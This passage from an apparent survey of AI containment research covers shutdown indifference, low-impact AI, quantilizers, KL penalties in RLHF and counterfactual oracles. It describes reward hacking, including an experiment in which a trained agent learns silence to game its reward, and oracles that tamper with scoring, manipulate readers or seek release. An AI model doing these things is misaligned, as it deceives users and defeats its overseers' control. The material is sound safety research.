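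Even if the weight is positive, the AI may ignore a real shutdown signal. The commenter supposed that impatient people would shut down an idle AI and patient people would not. The AI would then try to find out which kind of people it is dealing with, and shut down only if they are impatient. Armstrong agreed, and wrote that the AI has no particular desire to preserve the mechanism that lets people choose, but wants to learn what they would have chosen.

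### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use conditional probabilities to limit an AI's side effects. Their AI maximises u − μR, where u is an ordinary goal such as filtering spam, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight given to R. To calculate R, the AI compares the world given that a signal switched it on with the world given that the signal failed. A rare random event in an unstable gas can block the signal, as an event on the wire could in Armstrong's earlier design, so both conditions have positive probability. The designers also have to allow for people's response to a blocked signal, which would probably be to try to switch the AI on again.

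Zero probabilities reappear if the comparison is too detailed. A complete description of the world includes whether the AI is running, so every such description has probability zero either given X or given its opposite. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then infinite. The AI's utility would be minus infinity whatever it did, so all its actions would rank equally. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded measures instead, but have not shown that these work.

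They also suggest describing worlds only by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and defining R as the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. But with so many facts, every combination is extremely unlikely. Suppose there are 1,000 independent facts, each with two equally likely values, and the AI forces 900 of them to take one value. Each combination that remains possible has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so R is less than 10⁻³⁰, even though the AI controls most of the facts it was supposed to leave alone.

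To get useful work from such an AI, people can exempt its message from the penalty by comparing only worlds in which the same message appears. If the AI is off, nobody sends the message and this condition has probability zero, so Armstrong and Levinstein add a device that sends random messages. This tremble makes the probability positive but very small. A random text of 300 characters, drawn from 27 symbols, matches a given message with probability about 10⁻⁴²⁹, which a 64-bit floating-point number stores as zero.

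They also propose conditioning on success. The AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, or a random device picks one if the AI is off, and people later announce whether the chosen stock did best. A random pick does best once in 1,000 times, which is often enough to calculate with. The AI then has to keep the world similar to one in which the random pick happened to do best.

The article *low impact* reports that other researchers "mostly shot down" Armstrong's suggestions in this area, but still describes them as progress. *Low impact agency* (2023) found that even defining low impact was still a problem.

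In Armstrong and Levinstein's last design, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser will miss in those worlds anyway, so supplying the right coordinate counts as low impact. Both are actually switched on, so the laser hits. But if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each may see that the other is running. Each must then plan for a world that contradicts what it sees, and invent complicated explanations for the contradiction, such as a faulty camera or a decoy. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined, and doubt that they would still aim the laser.

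## Staying close to a trusted policy, from 2016

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to limit how much an AI changes the world, but had trouble defining change. Another approach limits how far the AI's behaviour departs from a policy that people already trust, such as what a careful person would do. Designers then don't have to list every possible harm, as long as the trusted policy rarely causes any.

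### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how it works. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If the trusted distribution gives 1,000 plans the same probability and q is 0.01, the agent picks one of the best 10, each with a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/1,000.

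Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof that this limits harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. For an action inside the best fraction, Q(a) is D(a)/q. For an action outside it, Q(a) is zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more and which the designers may not know. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

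Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1% by expected utility. Taylor also proved that no other policy gets a higher expected utility without making some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy.

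As q goes to zero, the agent becomes a maximiser over the actions that the trusted policy might take, and 1/q grows without bound. In the disaster example, the upper limit on the probability reaches 1 when q is one in a million, and so no longer restricts it.

Repeated choices weaken the bound much faster. Over ten choices at q = 0.1, the agent can make one particular sequence of actions 10 times as likely at every step, or ten billion times as likely overall. If only that sequence does harm, the bound on the disaster is 10,000, which is again useless. To keep the total factor to 10, the designers would have to set q to about 0.79 for each choice, so the agent would avoid only the worst fifth of its options. The problem is milder if each action does its harm separately, because the expected total is still at most 10 times the trusted policy's. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* develops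 a version for long tasks along these lines, in which the hidden harm is an unknown penalty in the reward function.

### Actions the trusted policy never takes

A quantilizer gives probability zero to any action that has probability zero under the trusted distribution D. This rules out good actions that the trusted policy would never take, but the bound on expected harm requires it. An action with D(a) = 0 adds nothing to the trusted policy's expected harm, even if it would destroy a city, so we can't infer anything about that action's harm from the trusted policy's safety.

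Carey points out that this problem affects many methods that mix imitation with optimisation. If the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel, every exact angle has probability zero. If it picks the single angle with the best combination of reward and similarity to human driving, there is no limit on the harm it could do. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee because it picks at random from a range of angles.

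The bound also assumes that the trusted policy has no hidden benefits. Suppose a worker's habits do equal amounts of harm and good that the utility function omits. The net harm is zero, but a quantilizer might drop the good habits and make the harmful ones 1/q times as common. If the hidden benefit of an action can be as much as 1, Carey's version of the theorem adds 1/q − 1 to the possible loss, or 99 at q = 0.01. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has any guarantee.

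Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learners in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one of the three that met the theorem's assumptions. The programs only approximated quantilizers, because they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games and did not have the players' actual probabilities.

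Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe, although nobody has inspected any particular apple. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. In language model training, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

### A penalty for departing from the original model

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the first model to earn high predicted rewards. The reward model makes mistakes that the first model can learn to exploit. To discourage this, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about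 the method, says that most implementations as of 2026 base the penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(x) is the new model's probability of producing the text x and π₀(x) is the original's, the divergence is

KL = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

and the training maximises the expected reward minus β · KL, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

A quantilizer limits the ratio π(x)/π₀(x) for every x. KL divergence is an average of the ratio's logarithm, so it can stay small even when one ratio is very large. Suppose training raises the probability of some text from one in a billion to one in a thousand and scales everything else down slightly. The text is now a million times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.013 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A quantilizer could do this only if q were one in a million or less.

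If π₀(x) is zero and π(x) is not, the divergence is infinite because the ratio has a zero in its denominator. This is useful because no finite reward can make up for an infinite penalty, so whatever is impossible for the original model stays impossible. But standard language models give every output a nonzero probability, so the penalty is always finite, and how well it works depends on how small the original model's probabilities are.

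The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple formula, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as updating the original model on the reward as if it were evidence:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here r(x) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies this formula for tasks such as mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In one example, the original model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. The best policy is correct 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.2. As β goes to zero, the probability of a wrong answer also goes to zero, and the correct answers keep their original proportions, with probabilities approaching 0.20, 0.44 and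 0.36.

At β = 0 there is no penalty and r(x)/β is undefined. Every policy that is always correct then has the same expected reward, including one that always gives the same answer. A program that evaluates the formula directly fails below about β = 0.0014, where exp(1/β) overflows a 64-bit number to infinity and the probability of a correct answer becomes infinity divided by infinity, or NaN. Programmers can prevent this by subtracting the largest reward before taking exponentials.

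A real model may be unable to represent the best policy exactly, in which case a small β can favour a poor substitute. Dymetman compares two candidates. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second scores higher when β is below about 0.064. Dymetman argues that this helps explain why models trained on such rewards often produce less varied answers, and sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts.

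Minimising a model's KL divergence from the limiting policy doesn't work as a way to train directly towards that policy if the model gives every answer nonzero probability. The limiting policy gives wrong answers probability zero, so the divergence is infinite for all such models and can't be used to rank them. Reversing the two arguments of the KL formula avoids this, because the average then covers only correct answers.

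### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the penalty still works when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real utility and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any decaying exponential, such as e^(−t/100). They prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

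The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all the outputs with a reward above t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each is worth more than t, this adds at least about c to the average reward. Here is the cost for c = 100 with two different tails:

| t | KL if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | KL if the chance is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 99.7 |
| 1 million | 0.0031 | 100 |
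| 1 billion | 0.0000045 | 100 |

The penalty shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail but stays near 100 with the exponential tail, where the smallest possible penalty for gaining 100 is about 95.

At t = 1 million, the new policy behaves like the original 99.99% of the time. In the remaining cases it produces outputs with huge rewards. If V has a light tail, these rewards are almost entirely error, and Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain in real utility goes to zero along with the divergence. The policy therefore appears very successful but is no more useful than the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

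The formula for the best policy also fails when the tail is heavy. The constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the original model, and a heavy tail makes this average infinite for every positive β. No policy is then best, because another always scores higher.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also increase real utility. They prove that real utility grows without bound as β goes to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In their example, the error is light-tailed and zero on average for every value of V, but occurs only when V is mediocre, so selecting for ever higher measured reward selects for mediocre outputs.

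They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

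So they found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models, although their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly have a heavy tail. Such a model cannot reach the theorem's limit, but its rewards can still follow a heavy-tailed curve far enough to cause the same behaviour.

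### Bounded rewards and stricter penalties

Developers can prevent the problem by limiting the reward of each output. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a divergence of 0.0031 can gain at most 0.4. The limit has to apply before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that if developers apply a bounded function to the average reward, the best-scoring policies again have a divergence near zero and almost no real gain.

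Bounding rewards also discards information. An agent that trades stocks should care about rare, enormous losses, but Kwa and colleagues note that a capped reward gives it no reason to distinguish them from moderate ones.

Another repair is to penalise large ratios more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

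D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(x)^α / π₀(x)^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio π(x)/π₀(x) as α grows without bound. A quantilizer keeps that logarithm at or below log(1/q), so intermediate values of α lie between the two methods. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the divergence of order 2 rises from 16 to 23 to 30 nats while the KL divergence approaches zero.

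This repair also fails when the tail is heavy enough. If the chance of exceeding t fell only as 1/t^1.5, the divergence of order 2 would also shrink to zero as t grew. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. That includes many heavy tails but not ones that fall as a power of t. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a related measure, the chi-squared divergence, because it shows how well a reward model's accuracy on the original policy carries over to a new one.

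### An imitator that cannot rule enough out

All these methods assume that people trust the original policy. With a language model, people can at most trust the humans who wrote its training text, and the model only imitates those humans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the model and the humans it imitates can make the penalty fail, even without heavy-tailed errors.

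They begin with a simple case in which the humans never take some action and the imitator gives it probability 0.001. This is an excellent imitation, since the humans' divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes takes the action they never take. Imitation training makes the humans' divergence from the imitator small, but safety depends on the agent's divergence from the humans.

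Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might be generating the humans' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that fits the humans' behaviour so far, and an event E that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and afterwards pursues the agent's reward by whatever means work best.
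3. Both programs fit the data equally well, so no amount of past data can favour the first. The second has less weight only because it is longer. If it is longer by n bits, it has at least 2^(−n) times the weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives reward-seeking after E a probability of about 2^(−n) or more, and an agent that waits for E and then seeks reward pays a penalty of at most about n · log 2.

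If the extra code takes 100 bits, the total penalty over the rest of the agent's life is at most about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. More training data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

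This is a theorem about an imitator that no computer can run. It becomes a safety problem if we also assume that nearly maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, such as taking control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to discover this.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward depended on how positive another model rated the student's replies. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would also say nothing, because an empty reply was rated neutral and reliably earned 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing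 less consistently.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the original model shows it once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats is enough for once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations lowered the divergence per token but did not make the silences rarer, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget is enough for an agent to settle on a simple behaviour that humans would not show. It did not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, and the behaviour it produced was far less serious than a catastrophe.

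Changing the divergence does not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues consider limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities instead of averaging the logarithms of their ratios. Under this limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

### Asking for help when uncertain

Their own fix is to use a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the humans' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns it. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The imitator gives them 0.6, 0 and 0. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it asks a human what to do.

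If the set includes the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do. It therefore gives zero probability to any action the humans would never take. An agent that might take such an action would have infinite KL divergence from the imitator, so any finite limit on the divergence rules the action out. The ordinary Bayesian imitator lacks this protection because it gives every action a positive probability.

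The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and waits for help. In an extreme case, the explanations differ so much that every action has probability zero, and the agent can only ask. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer. But without violating the theorem, the agent could still ask with probability 1/√n at its nth step, which is about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody had a practical way to train such an imitator. They suggested that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but would not recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

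### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The penalty does help with ordinary reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that language models trained with it performed much better than those trained without it. In the same experiments, the penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was pessimistic, meaning trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that the penalty gives near-optimal results only if either the measured reward is already good or the original policy performs well enough. Lowering β to allow more improvement also lets the agent exploit the reward's errors.

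Some alternatives have done better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the model towards regions where small changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. This outperformed a KL penalty across a range of language-model tasks and stopped models from fooling another model that graded their mathematics. For image generators, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward but gave a worse balance of reward and variety than the paper's own method without the penalty.

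Zhang and colleagues tested higher-order Rényi penalties on rewards they had made heavy-tailed and on token sequences chosen to fool the reward model. In both cases, the measured reward stayed closer to the true reward than it did with a KL penalty. These experiments support the repair, but they don't show how often trained reward models have heavy tails on their own.

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, which, according to Dymetman, they consider too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, similarly expects that agents that deliberately optimise less strongly, as quantilizers do, would lose too much performance for the method to be worthwhile.

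## Oracles rewarded only when nobody reads the answer, from 2017

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far an AI departs from a trusted policy. Another way to restrain an AI is to make it an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. An oracle can still change the world, because people act on its answers. In one of Armstrong's examples, an oracle forecasts that a company's share price will fall to zero. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. This makes the forecast perfectly accurate, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make it. *Predicting perverse donors* adds that a forecast could lead people into situations they would never have reached otherwise, if those situations are self-confirming enough and the AI can find them.

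In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only in the rare cases when nobody reads its answer.

### How the reward works

Each question is a separate episode with four steps:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profits next year. The oracle puts its answer, a, into a sealed system.
2. A random device determines whether the erasure event E happens. The oracle can neither predict nor influence it.
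3. If E does not happen, the episode ends with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known, scores the answer and pays the score as the reward.

Let the indicator I be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. If S is a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, the reward is

R = I · S(a, F).

For a forecast of a single number, S can be the negative of the squared error, −(a − F)². Let m be the expected value of F given E, and v its variance given E. The expected squared error of the answer a is then v + (a − m)², so the expected reward is

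−P(E) · (v + (a − m)²).

The oracle cannot change m or v, because nobody reads its answer when E happens. Its best answer is therefore m, the expected value of F given E. The factor P(E) multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same for any positive P(E).

This is a form of effective disbelief, because the oracle answers as if nobody will read the answer, although it predicts that people almost certainly will. Its users get to read nearly all the answers, but each one forecasts what would have happened if they had not seen it.

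The method works only if the oracle cannot rig E. With the squared-error score, the reward is never positive, so an oracle that could tamper with the random device would make sure people read its answer, to get 0 instead of −v. Adding a large constant to the score would make the oracle try to cause an erasure instead. Only a constant equal to v removes both incentives, and v varies from question to question.

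Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the design needs a reward at all. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) showed that it does not. A sequence predictor can read a record of past observations in which a marker follows every erasure. It can then predict the next observation given that an erasure has just happened. Comparing this with its prediction without the marker shows how much reading the answer might change the outcome.

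At P(E) = 0, the two versions fail in the same ways as the two forms of effective disbelief. The rewarded oracle is indifferent between all answers, and the sequence predictor's forecast is undefined. Armstrong found the same limit when extending the method to an AI that acts. The AI has to ignore some of its effects on the world, so it uses the probabilities those effects would have under a default action. Anything that can happen under the default action must then also be possible under every other action, or some of the conditional expectations are undefined.

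### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design by training a neural network with one layer of 128 neurons to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profits equalled a fixed base. If people read it, profits were 70% of the base plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero on those episodes, but not on the ones in which people read the forecast.

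For a company with a base of 6, the trained oracle announces 6. The announcement raises profits to 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A forecast p is self-confirming if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. Starting from 6, an oracle that learned from public forecasts would announce each resulting profit as its next forecast, giving 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on toward 10.5. The counterfactual oracle stays at 6, and its users have to work out how much the announcement will add.

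In a later simulation, Armstrong compared several designs on one task with answers from −5 to 5. One answer, 2.5, always came true and represented cheating, such as hacking the system or tricking the user. An oracle that could choose among 101 answers tried them all, found that 2.5 always came true, and from then on gave only that answer. Another oracle ignored its own influence and announced the average of past outcomes. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, it settled on a self-confirming answer with an average squared error of 16, and in the others it got stuck at −5.

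The counterfactual oracle's answer was erased in one turn out of ten. The oracle soon converged on the average outcome for those turns and had no reason to cheat, because cheating works only if someone reads the answer. Both experiments confirm the derivation in small worlds where the oracle cannot reach the random device or the scoring system. They do not test whether a capable oracle could be kept from reaching them.

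### What happens as erasures become rarer

Users want P(E) to be as small as possible, since each erasure deprives them of an answer. But lowering P(E) proportionally weakens the oracle's incentive to be accurate and gives it fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

| Probability of erasure | Expected cost of a scoring loss of 0.01 | Questions needed for 500 scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
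| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000001 | 5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00000001 | 500 million |

If the chance that nobody reads the answer is one in a million, giving an answer that scores 0.01 less than the best one lowers the oracle's expected reward by only 0.00000001. Any other incentive worth more than that outweighs the loss. Suppose a programming error adds 0.000001 to the reward whenever a user likes what they read. That outweighs almost any scoring loss smaller than 1, so the oracle would mostly try to please the user.

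At P(E) = 0, every answer has an expected reward of zero, including a message written to manipulate the reader. This failure can go unnoticed because the oracle still answers questions. Its answers depend on how the program breaks ties or on what it learned before.

Learning becomes slow well before that point. If the probability of an erasure is one in 10,000 and people ask 1,000 questions a day, the oracle needs almost 14 years to collect 500 scored answers.

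Learning can take far longer if the oracle treats the zeros from unerased episodes as evidence about its answers. Suppose one answer would always score 1 and another 0.99, and one episode in 10,000 is erased. With the zeros included, the answers' average rewards are 0.0001 and 0.000099. The oracle would have to try each answer about 200 million times before the typical random error in measuring this difference shrank to the size of the difference itself. If the oracle ignores the unerased episodes, one scored trial of each answer is enough. Readers of Armstrong's proposal raised this problem and suggested skipping the update whenever people read the answer.

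*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) treats an erasure as the random selection of an episode for training. The oracle learns by comparing its answer to an outcome that it could not affect, and it keeps learning while in use. The main advantage, which Dai takes from Christiano, is that an oracle that behaves well in training episodes should behave well in general, because those episodes cannot differ noticeably from the others if the oracle cannot predict which they are. In this version, a small P(E) makes updates rarer but not weaker.

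### Raising the probability or dividing by it

The simplest remedy is to raise P(E). At one in ten, 500 scored answers take only 5,000 questions, but people lose a tenth of the answers. They will be tempted to allow erasures only for questions that don't matter much. An urgent question then has an erasure probability of zero, and the oracle has no incentive to answer it accurately, however often other answers are erased. Christiano's argument also fails then, because the oracle can tell from the question whether it might be for training.

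Designers can also train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only to correct it as the world changes. Rubi and Johannes caution in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the two kinds of training can give different results. The historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's answer affected the outcome, so they do not determine what the oracle will do when its answer can affect the outcome.

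Another remedy is to divide the reward by P(E), as decision markets divide a score by the probability of an action. This restores the average incentive for every positive P(E), but when P(E) is small, the rewards are rare and large. If P(E) is one in a million, a score of 0.5 becomes a reward of 500,000, and the oracle still gets only about one scored answer per million questions. Capping rewards at 1 to keep training stable would undo most of this increase.

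Dividing also strengthens the incentive to tamper. An oracle that found a way to cause an erasure would gain almost 500,000 with the division and almost 0.5 without it. The incentive to be accurate grows by the same factor. At P(E) = 0 the division does not help, and a program that divides before checking whether an erasure happened gets 0/0.

### Other oracles and repeated questions

The derivation assumes that the oracle's answer has no effect on F when E happens. Hiding one oracle's answer may not ensure this if other oracles exist, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would presumably be evidence that more can exist. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which people see the other's forecast but not its own. Each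 therefore adjusts to the other, and they are in equilibrium only at a self-confirming forecast.

The company with a base of 6 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two identical oracles forecast its profits, and each has its own random device with an erasure probability of 0.01. When one forecast disappears, people still read the other 99% of the time. If both oracles answer x, the average profit in the scored cases is

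0.01 · 6 + 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6x),

and this equals x at about 10.4. The erasures have almost no effect, since the self-confirming forecast is 10.5. Raising the probability to 0.1 only lowers the answer to 9.5.

A commenter on Dai's post traced the problem to separate random number generators. If both oracles share a generator, their answers are erased together and both learn to answer 6. But this requires everyone with an oracle on the subject to cooperate. Without coordination, three oracles with an erasure probability of 1% each would all have their answers erased only once in a million questions.

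A single oracle can have the same problem if people ask it again. If an answer is erased before Armstrong's user, Alice, can read it, she may repeat the question. She will probably get to read the second answer, which then affects the outcome used to score the first. Rubi and Johannes expect users to repeat questions often, perhaps in different words, and add that answers to related questions can also reveal what an erased answer contained.

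One reader suggested having the oracle assume that nobody will read any of its future answers either. Armstrong replied that this makes the condition stranger and much less likely. If each erasure has a 1% chance, the chance of five in a row is one in 10 billion. Alice would also be very frustrated by then, and her behavior in that unlikely situation would determine all the oracle's answers. Armstrong thought it better to discourage people from asking again.

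Rubi and Johannes also consider conditions that do not involve hiding the answer:

- The oracle could predict a world in which it does not exist. People there would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, which would make the same kind of prediction about a third.
- It could predict a world in which nobody can build any oracle. This removes the loop, but such a world may be too different from ours to be useful. No random event can produce that world either, so nobody can train the oracle on what happens there.
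- It could predict a world in which a much simpler oracle answers in its place. This keeps the world close to ours, and the simple oracle's answers do not depend on the real one's.

Armstrong's simulation worked like the last of these, because each erasure replaced the oracle's answer with a public forecast of zero. If the replacement forecast for the company were always 6, people would read it, profits would be 7.8, and the counterfactual oracle would learn to answer 7.8. That answer is closer than 6 to what would happen if people read the oracle's forecast, but it is still not self-confirming. Training is possible because the condition has a positive probability, but whoever chooses the replacement has some influence over the answer.

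### What the oracle learns to want

The reward function does not determine what a trained oracle will pursue. Dai first thought that hacking was impossible if an automatic system compared a sealed answer with an independent outcome. Alex Turner objected that this system is still a physical object that a capable oracle might affect. Dai came to agree that training cannot distinguish an oracle that minimises its real error from one that minimises the error the system records, because they behave identically until one has a chance to tamper. Even an oracle that minimises its real error might try to change the outcome to match its answer.

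Another reader asked what would stop an oracle from answering every question with a message that persuades people to release it. Alice would eventually read one, even if most were erased. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic. The episode ends before Alice reads anything, so an oracle that cares only about the current reward gains nothing from being released later. Rubi and Johannes think that training may well produce an oracle like this by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. An oracle that cared about its total accuracy over all future questions could distort an answer to make people ask it easier ones.

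An oracle that cares only about the current episode may still be unsafe if it treats its own answer as evidence. A commenter suggested that such an oracle could reason that if it sends a dangerous message, similar oracles probably did so in the past, and one of them may already be free and able to release it within the episode. Sending the message would not cause any of this, but the oracle's expected reward is higher conditional on that answer. This is the same problem as in Jeffrey's version of expected utility, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world.

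### Messages from the erasure world

An oracle with no incentive to manipulate anyone can still pass on a manipulative message. Suppose people ask it to predict a document that somebody will write next year. The oracle outputs what the document would contain if nobody saw the prediction. If a hostile AI arises in that world before the year is over, it can write the document and include instructions for building a copy of itself. The oracle predicts the document accurately, and people in the real world read the instructions.

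The commenter who raised this concern argued that such messages could travel back through decades, passing from each oracle to the one before it if the periods they predict overlap. Relying on oracles to solve AI safety would make the problem worse, because that work would go badly in the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer.

Another commenter replied that the hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain influence in one where the erasure did not happen. An AI that weighs both worlds by their original probabilities might make this trade, though one that cares only about the world it finds itself in would not. Rare erasures would make the trade more attractive, since at P(E) = 0.01 the world in which people read the answer is 99 times as likely as the one in which the AI exists. The same commenter thought it too sweeping to rule out all such oracles, because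 using them could still be the best option, depending on the probabilities.

The discussion produced a partial repair in which everyone stops using oracles for N days whenever an erasure affects a question about the next N days. The world the oracle predicts then contains no other oracle that could relay a message from further in the future. Since erasures are rare, the pauses would be too, and insurance could compensate people who had paid for answers. However, a hostile AI that arises within the N days could still send a message back once, and the repair depends on people keeping to the pause.

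Dai lists a related danger that does not require a message to another world. A hostile AI or government might take control of the system that scores the oracle, and the oracle would foresee this and give the answers that its future controller will reward. Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of permitted answers, which leaves little room for a harmful message, though two such oracles could each deliver part of one.

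### Predictions that change what they predict

Later research has looked more closely at what happens without erasures. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty when a forecast affects the outcome. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability p, the real probability becomes

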